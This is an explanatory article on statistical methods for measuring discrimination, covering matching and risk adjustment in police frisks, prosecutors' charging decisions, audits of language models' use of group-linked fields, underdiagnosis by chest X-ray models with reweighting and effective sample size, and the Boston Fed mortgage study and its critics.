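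His example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Suppose 60% of white and 20% of Black applicants have a diploma, and an employer hires half of those with one and nobody else. It then hires 30% of white and 10% of Black applicants. The gap is zero among people with the same diploma status, so an auditor who matched on diplomas would miss the rule that caused the 20-point gap.

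Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, proposed a way to avoid this when a decision has a clear purpose, such as frisking someone to look for weapons. They used records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. They trained a model on people frisked in the first two years to predict, from all the recorded features, who had a weapon. They then estimated this risk for everyone stopped in the last two years and compared groups' frisk rates at equal risk. The model's inputs included race, because leaving it out could misstate one group's risk.

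| Comparison | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | about 1.7 |
| Adjusted for nearly all recorded features | about 1.2 |
| Adjusted for estimated risk of having a weapon | about 2 |

Adjusting for everything shrinks the gap because officers recorded things like "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but hardly predicted weapons. Adjusting for risk widens it because the white people police stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7%) than the Black (1.5%) or Hispanic (1.7%) people they stopped.

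The two adjustments measure different things. In a simulation, Jung and colleagues made frisks depend on the recorded features but not on race. Adjusting for all the features correctly showed almost no effect of race. But at equal risk, the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people, because the simulated officers relied on features that did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. Under US law, using race itself is *disparate treatment*, and unjustified harm to one group, whatever the intent, is *disparate impact*.

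The method requires a well-measured outcome and agreement on what the decision is for. It also requires estimating the risk of people whom officers didn't frisk. Errors in those estimates probably didn't produce the gap, because it remained when the researchers allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The method can't be applied to the Berkeley admissions table, which includes neither the applicants' qualifications nor how the admitted students later did.

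### Can two people differ only in race?

Some critics object to comparing people who are identical except for race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is a social status built from practices such as segregation and unequal access to jobs. An analyst who removes everything connected with those practices is left only with signs such as skin colour, which don't explain why discrimination is wrong. On this view, debating which features to match on means debating what counts as a fair basis for a decision.

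Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal diagrams of Berkeley admissions, which have one arrow from sex to department and another from sex to admission. Using such a diagram means assuming that one arrow could be changed without changing the others. But if being a woman in a society partly means being steered towards certain subjects, then choosing those subjects isn't a separate effect of a woman's sex, and the diagram wrongly separates the two.

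Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend a narrower version of the comparison. They ask how a prosecutor's decision would change if the police report described the same arrested person as white instead of Black. This requires changing only a few words in a file. The prosecutor sees the file after the arrest, so the analyst can hold the rest of it fixed even if the arrest was discriminatory. The estimate needs overlap between the groups, and data on everything that differs by race and affects the prosecutor's decision.

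They applied this to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offence and other features, the rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people, with an interval from −1.8 to 0.2. A missing feature as informative as the alleged offence could change the sign of this difference, so the result is only moderate evidence that the prosecutors were even-handed. The result also doesn't cover what happened before prosecutors saw the file. In drug possession cases, they charged Black and white people at nearly the same rate, yet 62% of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents.

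Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that people don't perceive race separately from everything else. In a society that believes in witches, people see a woman who waves a stick and mutters as talking to herself, but if she wears a pointed hat, they see her as casting a spell. They cite a similar effect in an experiment where people were more likely to see a shove as violent if the person pushing was Black. They want researchers to say what they think a perception of race includes and why people who share certain features deserve equal treatment, but they don't object to testing for discrimination.

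This objection is strongest when the decision-maker recorded the features. If a prosecutor reads the same report more harshly because it describes a Black person, Gaebler and colleagues' method counts that as discrimination, since the report hasn't changed. But "furtive movements" is an officer's own description of someone whose race the officer could already see. Adjusting for it would hide part of the bias the audit is meant to find. Gaebler and colleagues' method also rules out this adjustment, because it requires features that were fixed before the decision-maker perceived the person's race.

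The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Both accept that an equal charging rate doesn't show that the whole system is fair. The critics reasonably ask analysts to justify each feature they match on, and analysts can do this without giving up matched comparisons. Silber's three matches come close to meeting this demand, because it is clear which differences each one removes.

### What a feature predicts

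An auditor of a language model has to make the same judgement about the fields in a person's record. If changing a field changes the model's answer, the model may be using real information or an irrelevant stand-in for the group. In August 2026, Wu and Xiao distinguished these two cases by controlling how predictive the fields were.

In the simulated choice between two patients, *reliance* is how much a patient's chance of being picked changes, on average, when the fields linked to a hidden group label switch to the other group's values. When those fields predicted nothing, average reliance was zero for a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same eighty examples the models saw, but it was not zero for the models.

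| Model | Reliance on uninformative fields | Extra reliance with ordered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 points | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 points | 5.6 points (interval includes zero) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 points | 16.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 points | 5.3 points |

The researchers then made the fields more informative in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. For every 10 points that the regression's reliance rose, the models' reliance rose by only about half a point on average. A repeat measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave about 3 points. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the right answer was zero and 21 points when the regression's was 23. An audit that measured only whether decisions changed would have given similar results for both cases, although DeepSeek's reliance was almost entirely unjustified in the first and about right in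 the second.

One possible cause appears in the last column of the table, which compares labels that form a scale, from "level 1" to "level 4", with arbitrary two-letter codes for the same categories. The models seem to have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need, even though the examples didn't support this. Income bands and neighbourhood deprivation scores also form scales, so it makes sense to audit them first.

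In a test with real hospital records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly relied on the type of insurance and the source of admission when these features had no predictive value (0.2 points). But when the researchers made one type of insurance informative enough to justify 10.4 points of reliance, switching a patient to it changed the model's choices by 40.3 points. Accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall with reliance, so it can't replace this kind of audit.

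When a feature differs a lot between groups, the analyst should therefore also check how well it predicts the outcome that the decision is meant to serve. The analyst can do this by comparing people in the same group who differ on that feature but are otherwise similar. If the feature doesn't predict the outcome, as with the diploma in *Griggs*, the analyst should leave it out of the match, so that any use of it shows up in the measured gap between groups. If it does predict the outcome, leaving it out may make a fair decision look biased.

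A feature that predicts survival well isn't necessarily fair to match on. Stage at diagnosis, for example, predicts survival very well, partly because it reflects who had access to screening. For a feature like this, the analyst should report the gap both with and without matching on it.

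## Chest X-ray models: reweighting and resampling the test data

Silber's team made its groups comparable by selecting white women who resembled the Black women. An analyst can also keep everyone and reweight or resample the data until the groups match on the chosen features. A dispute about software that reads chest X-rays shows what these methods can and can't settle.

### More missed disease in under-served groups

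For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections of X-rays. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (112,120). Each image has labels for the diseases it shows, or the label "no finding" if it shows none. They counted a case as missed when the model predicted "no finding" for an image with a disease label, and used the same cut-off for all patients.

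In the Boston data, the model missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid. It also flagged healthy people in these groups as ill less often. If the model had simply been noisier for these groups, both kinds of error should have gone up. Women and younger patients also fared worst at Stanford, but in the NIH data, men and people over 80 fared worst, perhaps because that hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

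### Age, disease rates and labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in the data could produce such results. The groups differed in age and in how often they were ill. Among Black women in CheXpert, 9% of those over 40 and 21% of those under 40 had "no finding", compared with 7% and 15% of white women in the same age groups. A single cut-off will produce different error rates in groups that differ this much.

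Their other objection was about the labels. If doctors overlook disease in one group, some of its ill patients are labelled "no finding", and a random split puts the same kind of mistake into both the training and test data. For example, if a group had 100 ill and 100 healthy patients and doctors missed 20 of the ill, a perfect model would flag those 20 and appear to be wrong about 20 of the 120 patients labelled "no finding". A model that had learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes would get a perfect score.

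This objection weakens any conclusion from the data, but it doesn't explain the 2021 result very well. In the example, the perfect model seems to find too much disease in the group that doctors neglected, whereas the models Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied found too little. That pattern fits either a difference in the patients or a model that amplifies the doctors' mistakes.

A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), also called for adjustment before anyone attributed the gap to group membership. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both letters. In their original paper, they had already argued that rates of missed disease should be equal even where the groups' disease rates differ, because the patients the model misses are at a disadvantage either way.

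### The resampled test sets

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the argument about age and disease rates. They used 127,118 scans from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, all from patients recorded as white, Asian or Black. The table below includes pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs.

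| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert: mean age | 64 | 61 | 56 |
| CheXpert: "no finding" | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| CheXpert: pleural effusion | 41% | 42% | 33% |
| MIMIC-CXR: mean age | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| MIMIC-CXR: "no finding" | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| MIMIC-CXR: pleural effusion | 27% | 27% | 16% |

They set the cut-off for each condition so that the model's false positive rate was 20% over all patients. Without changing the models, they then built new test sets by drawing scans from the old ones, allowing repeats, so that the three groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates. The next table shows the share of ill patients' scans that the model missed before and after resampling.

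| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Any disease, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 23% → 22% | 22% → 20% | 29% → 28% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 16% → 15% | 16% → 18% | 21% → 20% |

For disease in general, the gap between Black and white patients disappeared at Stanford and fell from 6 points to 1 in Boston. For pleural effusion, it stayed at 6 points at Stanford and 5 in Boston.

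Equalising the share of ill patients can't have closed the general gap, because the missed-disease rate is calculated only among the ill. The change must have come from age or from which diseases the ill patients had, and both are plausible. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one model's rate of missed disease in MIMIC differed by about 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80, so even a modest difference in age mix matters. In the Boston test set, 38% of the ill white patients' scans showed pleural effusion, compared with 26% of the ill Black patients' scans. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusions were less common among missed cases than among ill patients in general. A group with fewer effusions will therefore have a higher missed-disease rate, even if the model detects each disease equally well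 in every group.

Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models really were worse at detecting effusions in Black patients. The evidence is stronger at Stanford. They also measured the AUC, the share of pairs of one ill and one healthy scan in which the model scores the ill scan higher. After resampling, the AUC for effusions at Stanford was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients. In Boston it was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients, so the model there ranked Black patients' scans at least as well as white patients'. It missed more effusions in Black patients because of where the shared cut-off fell.

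The researchers also tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's patients. The gaps hardly changed, which they took as a sign that the gaps came from the test patients rather than the training data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because software labeled both hospitals' X-rays from radiologists' reports, and any errors common to both sets of labels would remain after the swap.

The resampled result is consistent with the 2021 finding. A Boston hospital that installed this model would still miss disease in 25% of scans from ill Black patients and 19% of scans from ill white patients. Resampling shows that most of this gap would disappear if the two groups had the same mix of ages and diseases.

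### How to reweight

Resampling applies the weights through random draws, so a scan with twice the weight has twice the chance of being drawn. Using the weights directly avoids the extra randomness.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 ill patients from group A and 1,000 from group B. Patients under 50 make up 20% of group A and 50% of group B. The model misses disease in 15% of the older patients in each group, but in 24% of the younger patients in A and 34% of those in B. Overall, it misses disease in 16.8% of A and 24.5% of B, a gap of 7.7 percentage points.

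The analyst first uses age to estimate each patient's propensity score $e$ for group B. The score is 500/700 = 0.71 for younger patients and 500/1,300 = 0.38 for older ones. With many features, this step needs a cross-fitted model. The analyst then turns the scores into weights, checks that the weighted groups have the same age mix, and recalculates the two rates. The formula for the weights determines which population the result describes.

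| Method | Weight in A | Weight in B | Population described | Share under 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, A to B | $e/(1-e)$ | 1 | Patients like group B | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Density ratio, B to A | 1 | $(1-e)/e$ | Patients like group A | 20% | 2.0 points |
| Inverse propensity | $1/(1-e)$ | $1/e$ | Both groups together | 35% | 3.5 points |
| Overlap weights | $e$ | $1-e$ | Patients common in both groups | 32% | 3.2 points |

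In the first row, each younger patient in A has a weight of 2.5 and each older patient 0.625, so the 200 younger patients have the same total weight as the 800 older ones. All four answers are correct, but for different populations. The model treats the groups differently only among younger patients, so the gap grows with their share of the population. A report of an adjusted gap is therefore incomplete unless it names the population.

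The density ratio and inverse propensity weights can become very large when $e$ is close to 0 or 1. Overlap weights never exceed 1, and they approach zero for patients with few counterparts in the other group. But they produce a weighted population that nobody chose and that may not resemble the patients of any real hospital.

*Entropy balancing*, which the political scientist Jens Hainmueller proposed in 2012, doesn't need a propensity model. The analyst lists the averages that should agree, such as mean age and the share of women, and a computer finds the weights that achieve this while staying as close to equal as possible. They have the form

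$$w_i \propto e^{\lambda_1 x_{i1} + \lambda_2 x_{i2} + \dots}$$

where $x_{i1}$, $x_{i2}$ and so on are person $i$'s features and the $\lambda$s are the numbers that make the averages match. The result describes whichever group supplied the target averages. In the example it gives the same weights as the first row. The method guarantees only what the analyst lists, so a group of 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds could match a group of 50-year-olds on mean age. If the target average lies outside the range of the data, no solution exists, which is a useful warning.

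Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting everyone by the probability of belonging to group B, which also avoids extreme weights. But this method compares the weighted result with B's own rate, so members of B are on both sides of the comparison, which shrinks the gap. In the example, the gap would be 1.4 points instead of 5.0.

Weights can also isolate the effect of one cause at a time. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes separate weights for each mechanism, which researchers estimate by training classifiers to distinguish one hospital's data from another's. They can then estimate how performance would change if, for example, only the way hospitals annotate scans changed and the scanners stayed the same.

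### Weights for training are a different tool

In fairness research, "reweighing" often means a method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012 for training a model. Each training example in group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

so that group and label are no longer associated. In the Boston training data, 31% of all scans and 40% of Black patients' scans have "no finding". A Black patient's "no finding" scan therefore counts 0.31/0.40 = 0.78 times, and a Black patient's scan with a disease counts 1.15 times.

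This produces a different model but doesn't change the test patients, whose ages, diseases and labels still differ between groups. A gap in the new model's errors is therefore just as hard to interpret as one in the old model's. Applying the same weights to the test data wouldn't help either, because all ill patients in one group have the same weight, which cancels when the analyst calculates their missed-disease rate.

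Training weights can still be useful for changing a model's behaviour. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines their direct effects on demographic parity and gaps in false negative rates in healthcare. But the effects can conflict. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, the researchers tried to reduce a gap between men and women in pneumonia detection. Balancing the sexes in the training samples left an AUC gap of 0.027, and a second technique, which penalises a model for encoding sex, reduced it to 0.003. Together, the two methods reduced the excess false alarms among women but widened the gap in the share of pneumonia cases the model detected.

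### What reweighting costs

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise because a few people have a large say in it. If each person's result has variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w^2/(\sum w)^2$, while a plain average of $n$ people has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

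In the example, weighting group A to match B's age mix gives an effective sample size of $1{,}000^2/(200 \times 2.5^2 + 800 \times 0.625^2) = 640$, so the 1,000 patients provide as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones.

For a normally distributed feature there is a simple formula. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, a mean of 0 in the group to be reweighted and a mean of $d$ in the target group. The weight is the ratio of the two densities, and its averages over the first group are

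$$w(x) = e^{dx - d^2/2}, \qquad E[w] = 1, \qquad E[w^2] = e^{d^2}$$

The effective sample size after reweighting is a fraction $E[w]^2/E[w^2] = e^{-d^2}$ of the original. The third column below gives the number of patients needed for an effective sample of 400, which is enough to estimate a 20% miss rate to within about 4 percentage points. The last column is for groups of equal size.

| Shift $d$ | Fraction left | Patients needed | Fraction left with overlap weights |
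|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 510 | 94% |
| 1 | 37% | 1,090 | 80% |
| 2 | 2% | 21,800 | 45% |

When the groups differ by half a standard deviation, reweighting reduces the effective sample size only a little. At one standard deviation the reduction is large but often acceptable. At two, it would take 21,800 reweighted patients to learn as much as from 400 patients in the target group, so the analyst should recruit the 400. The loss is also easy to underestimate at this shift. In a sample of 1,000, only about 23 people lie above the target group's mean, and they must represent half of that group. The most extreme people, who would have the largest weights, may be missing from the sample, in which case the effective sample size calculated from it will be too high.

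Even when the groups' averages are two standard deviations apart, overlap weights keep an effective sample size of 45% of the original. But the comparison then describes people halfway between the groups, who are one standard deviation from either average.

With several normally distributed features, $d$ is the groups' combined distance across all of them. In the census example, 16 independent features leave 24% of the sample, and 100 leave about one person in 8,000. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched men and women in the Adult income data on propensity scores, which kept only 19% of the test set. The gap in favourable predictions was zero among the matched people, but this is no evidence about the other 81%.

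Black and white patients at Stanford differ in age by only about half a standard deviation, so reweighting the X-rays on age alone would still leave roughly 79% of the sample. That should make the confidence intervals slightly wider, but the published ones got narrower after resampling. For Black patients without disease, the interval for the share the model correctly cleared was 80% to 88% in the original test set, based on 312 scans, and 80% to 82% in the resampled one. The calculation probably treated repeated copies of a scan as new scans, although drawing the same 312 scans more often adds no information.

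Treating several images of one patient as independent causes a similar error. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, shuffled race labels among patients so that any difference between groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant difference in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that kept each patient's images together. The 3-point gap at Stanford may be partly due to chance, since it comes from 879 Black patients with about three scans each.

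### When to expect unequal performance

Weighting on a feature removes a performance gap only if that feature is what differs between the groups. Even then, unequal performance can be normal. Suppose half of group A has a 10% risk of disease and the other half has a 90% risk, while the two halves of group B have risks of 40% and 60%. A model that predicts everyone's exact risk will classify 90% of group A and 60% of group B correctly. No model can do better, so the gap is not evidence of unfair treatment.

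Pfohl and colleagues worked out which gaps weighting can explain, depending on how the groups differ. The table applies to models that don't use group membership as an input.

| How the groups differ | What explains a performance gap |
|---|---|
| Features differ, but people with the same features have the same risk | The features |
| Disease rates differ, but the disease looks the same in both groups | The outcome |
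| Features are the same, but the risk at given features differs | Neither |
| Disease rates are the same, but the disease looks different | Neither |

If the model is as accurate as possible for each group, weighting on its risk scores explains the gap in all four cases. So if a gap remains among people with the same score, the score means different things in the two groups.

In the second row, the rates of missed disease and false alarms should be equal without any adjustment, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome. So if the rate of missed disease differs between racial groups, as in the X-ray studies, something besides the overall disease rate must also differ. Overall accuracy, however, depends on the disease rate and can hide a problem. In US intensive care data, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) attributes a racial difference in the accuracy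 of death predictions entirely to different death rates. But at any given death rate, the predictions performed worse for African American patients, whose risk estimates were badly miscalibrated.

Pfohl and colleagues also applied their method to US census data. Differences in recorded features explained much of the racial gap in a model's performance when it predicted income, but generally not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race to the model improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people of different races with the same recorded features had different chances of being enrolled.

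Weighting can't control for an unrecorded feature or correct a wrong label. It may also fail if both illness and group membership affected who entered the data, unless the analyst knows how they did so. For example, white patients with a disease might be more likely to reach the hospital than other patients with the same disease.

### Comparing patients within one hospital

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the X-ray results hold more generally. They built 117 models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine *encoders*, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. The AUC differed significantly by race in 40 models when they pooled the two hospitals' patients, but in none when they analyzed each hospital separately. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so the pooled comparison by race was partly a comparison between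 hospitals.

False alarm rates did differ significantly by race within hospitals, in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy scans in Boston and 6 at Stanford. When the researchers compared patients of similar age with the same type of X-ray in the same hospital, the gap was still significant in 88 of the 117 models, so age and X-ray type don't explain it. This doesn't contradict the result from Glocker and colleagues, who closed most of the gap in missed disease, a different error. They also balanced disease rates and left out Hispanic patients, who had the fewest false alarms in most of the Boston models.

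Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically raised a false alarm for 13% of Hispanic patients' healthy scans and 28% of white patients'. The lower rate wasn't an advantage for Hispanic patients, because the models also detected only 50% of their disease, compared with 70% for white patients. The models gave Hispanic patients lower scores whether they were ill or not.

Adjusting for age greatly reduced the gap in false alarms between insurance groups. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the scans in the Medicare group and 28% in the Medicaid group. Comparing patients of similar age reduced the number of models with a significant gap from 116 to 18. Some of this drop occurred because the comparison used smaller groups, which makes any gap harder to detect. But the median gap also fell, from about 7 points above what chance would produce to about 1 point above it.

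Balancing the training data by race didn't help. The median gap was 9.6 points for encoders trained on balanced data and 8.9 points for those trained on the original mix. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals check each group's cut-off before retraining a model, though they didn't test this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had objected to separate cut-offs in 2021 because the hospital would have to know each patient's race, small groups provide too little data to set a cut-off reliably, and equalising missed disease could make false alarms more unequal.

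New cut-offs would also reflect any errors in the labels. Bernhardt and colleagues report that CheXpert's "no finding" labels had an F1 score as low as 0.76 when compared with radiologists' readings. They consider relabelling the most effective remedy for biased labels, and perhaps the only one. A hospital could start with a small sample, asking radiologists to re-read 400 "no finding" scans from each group without knowing the patients' race. If doctors had overlooked disease in 10% of these scans in one group and 5% in the other, the re-reading would probably reveal the difference.

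## Mortgage applications: collecting the variables that were missing

Matching and reweighting can use only the features in the file, so if the file lacks something lenders rely on, someone has to collect it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston did this in the early 1990s, after new data showed large racial gaps in mortgage denials.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 makes US lenders report on their mortgages. From 1990, the reports listed each application with the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. *Home Mortgage Lending by the Numbers* (Avery, Beeson and Sniderman, 1993) reports that lenders nationwide denied Black and Hispanic applicants about twice as often as white applicants. In Boston the ratio was 2.7 to 1, and lenders turned down high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white ones. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories,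 debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

### The Boston study

Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, asked 131 lenders for 38 further pieces of information about each applicant. They wanted the files of all the Black and Hispanic people who had applied to these lenders in 1990, and of 3,300 white applicants chosen at random. They decided against choosing white applicants similar to the minority applicants, because they would have had to decide in advance which features caused denials. Supplying the data took lenders about an hour and $30 per application.

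The final sample had 2,340 white and 722 minority applicants. Lenders had denied 10.3% of the white applicants and 28.1% of the minority applicants, a gap of 17.8 points. The new variables supported part of the lenders' argument:

| | White, approved | White, denied | Minority, approved | Minority, denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor credit history | 14.6% | 38.9% | 23.4% | 51.5% |
| Loan as a share of home value (median) | 77% | 83% | 85% | 90% |
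| Debt payments as a share of income (median) | 33% | 37% | 34% | 38% |
| Net wealth (median) | $93,000 | $75,000 | $39,000 | $33,000 |

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression that included race, credit history, debts, loan size, employment and the riskiness of the neighbourhood. With the variables other than race held constant, the odds of denial were about twice as high for minority applicants as for white applicants. The Boston Fed (2020), in a summary of the published study, reports that people with the white applicants' features would be denied 17% of the time if they were minority applicants and 11% if they were white. For people with the minority applicants' features, the rates would be 28% and 20%. The unexplained gap is therefore 6 or 8 percentage points, depending on which group's features the analyst uses.

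Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants whose records had no flaws, so race made little difference for applicants with such records. But fewer than one in five borrowers had no flaws in their records, and lenders had a lot of freedom to decide which flaws to overlook.

In the journal version of the study, which had the same title, Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) wrote that the original disclosure data had made it "impossible" to draw any conclusion about the role of race.

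### How a missing variable creates a false gap

Suppose the probability of denial is

$$Y = \alpha + \tau Z + \beta X + \gamma U$$

where $Z$ is 1 for minority applicants and 0 for white ones, $X$ is a recorded feature and $U$ is a missing one. Suppose also that $U$ is higher by $\delta$, on average, for minority applicants than for white applicants with the same $X$. A regression without $U$ then gives a racial gap of

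$$\hat{\tau} = \tau + \gamma\delta$$

The false part, $\gamma\delta$, is the missing variable's effect on the decision multiplied by how much the variable differs between the groups. If either is zero, leaving the variable out causes no error.

The Boston figures provide an example. Combining approved and denied applicants, 31.3% of the minority applicants and 17.1% of the white applicants had a poor credit history, so $\delta$ is 14.2 points. Lenders denied 23.4% of the white applicants with a poor credit history and 7.6% of the others, so $\gamma$ is 15.8 points. The product is 0.142 × 15.8 = 2.2 points. Taken alone, credit history therefore accounts for 2.2 of the 17.8 points between the groups. (In a full regression the figure would be different, because people with poor credit often have other weaknesses too.)

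### The critics and the reruns

Critics said that the data contained errors, that important variables were still missing and that the model had the wrong form. In 1995 Browne and Tootell, who had helped write the study, reran the regression with changes in response. A coefficient of 0.62 means that the odds of denial were 1.9 times as high for minority applicants.

| Change | Race coefficient |
|---|---|
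| None | 0.62 |
| Leave out extreme values | 0.62 |
| Use one critic's corrected data | 0.55 |
| Assume loan-to-value ratio matters half as much | 0.70 |
| Assume it matters 40% more | 0.62 |
| Add whether the applicant gave unverifiable information | 0.57 |
| Add whether credit history met the lender's guidelines | 0.47 |

All seven coefficients are statistically significant.

Browne and Tootell argued that random errors in the other variables wouldn't normally bias the race coefficient, but they do when the groups differ on those variables. As with test scores, adjusting for an error-prone credit history removes only part of the real difference. The rerun with corrected data is better evidence. It lowered the coefficient a little, as this would predict, but most of the racial gap remained.

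The last row caused the most argument. American Banker's *Boston Fed's Bias Study Was Deeply Flawed* reports that adding four variables, including the last two in the table, reduced the excess in minority denials from 60% to 23%. Browne and Tootell objected that lenders had answered the question about guidelines after deciding on the loan. The answers depended strongly on race, and also on factors unrelated to credit history, such as the size of the loan. Adjusting for them can therefore hide bias, as with the "furtive movements" that New York police recorded. The coefficient of 0.47 is probably too low, although the answers may contain real information about applicants.

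An increase in the loan from 85% to 90% of a home's value surely matters more to a lender than one from 50% to 55%, but the original regression didn't allow for this. In *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study*, written for a US bank regulator, Glennon and Stengel (1994) tried models with thresholds to capture such differences. Several fitted better than the original, but race still had a large effect.

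They also fitted separate models for white and minority applicants and found that differences in features explained 56% of the gap, leaving 44% unexplained. They thought the Boston study had left 56% unexplained, but this looks like a mix-up, because the Boston figures also leave 44% unexplained (28.1 − 20.2 = 7.9 of the 17.8 points).

Some critics split the sample by type of property. Among 393 buyers of buildings with two to four homes, the race coefficient was only 0.08. But with so few people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.71, so the result is compatible with the effect in the whole sample.

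Critics also made an argument that did not need the missing variables. If lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, approved minority borrowers should default less often than approved white borrowers, and critics saw no sign of this in Boston's foreclosure rates. Browne and Tootell used invented numbers to show why this test can fail. In their example, a lender accepts white applicants with a default risk of up to 5% but minority applicants only up to 4%. Because a larger share of the white applicants are very safe, approved white borrowers default 2.3% of the time and approved minority borrowers 2.4%, despite the stricter standard.

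### Could one more variable change the conclusion?

No study can record every variable, but the formula shows how much a missing one would have to matter. To explain away the 8-point gap in Boston, $\gamma\delta$ has to reach 8 points. A flaw that raises the denial rate by 20 points would have to be 40 points more common among minority applicants than among otherwise similar white applicants. If it raised the denial rate by 40 points, a 20-point difference would be enough.

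For comparison, poor credit history, which the study recorded, accounted for 2.2 points on its own. The missing variable would have to be nearly four times as important to explain the whole gap. It would have to account for only about 5 points to make the gap statistically insignificant, because the interval around the estimate runs from roughly 5 to 11, but that is still more than twice the contribution of credit history.

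A variable can strongly predict denial and still leave the racial gap almost unchanged. Having unverifiable information multiplied an applicant's odds of denial by about 20, but controlling for it only reduced the race coefficient from 0.62 to 0.57. Among applicants whose other features were equal, the groups probably didn't differ much in how often their information was unverifiable.

An analyst can do this calculation before paying for new data. If no plausible values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ would change the conclusion, collecting the variable isn't worth the money for this purpose. If some values might, the analyst can run a pilot first. With 200 people from each group, the analyst can estimate the difference in a yes/no feature to within about 10 points. At Boston's price of $30 a file, the pilot would cost $12,000, compared with the estimated $135,000 that lenders spent on the full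 survey.

### The disclosure data since 2018

Since 2018, most US lenders have had to report each applicant's credit score, debt payments relative to income and loan size relative to the home's value. They must also report the result of any automated underwriting system, software that recommends whether to approve a loan. Credit scores are available only in a confidential version of the data.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses the confidential data for 2018 and 2019. It covers nearly 9 million applications for standard 30-year loans that had gone through one of three government-backed underwriting systems. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were on average about 40 points lower than white applicants' scores.

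| Adjusted for | Black–white gap in denials | Hispanic–white gap in denials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also credit score, debts, loan size, income, county, lender and others | 2 points | 1 point |

The unexplained gap of 2 points is much smaller than the 8-point gap in Boston. Bhutta and his co-authors attribute the fall to better compliance with fair-lending law, because both studies adjusted for detailed financial information.

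The data still lack some things that lenders consider, such as cash reserves and time in the current job. The researchers tested whether this matters by using the software's recommendations, since the software isn't allowed to use race or neighbourhood. It recommended approval 1.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded features, so the two groups must differ on something that the software uses and the researchers couldn't see. There was almost no such difference for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this test doesn't help to explain their excess denials.

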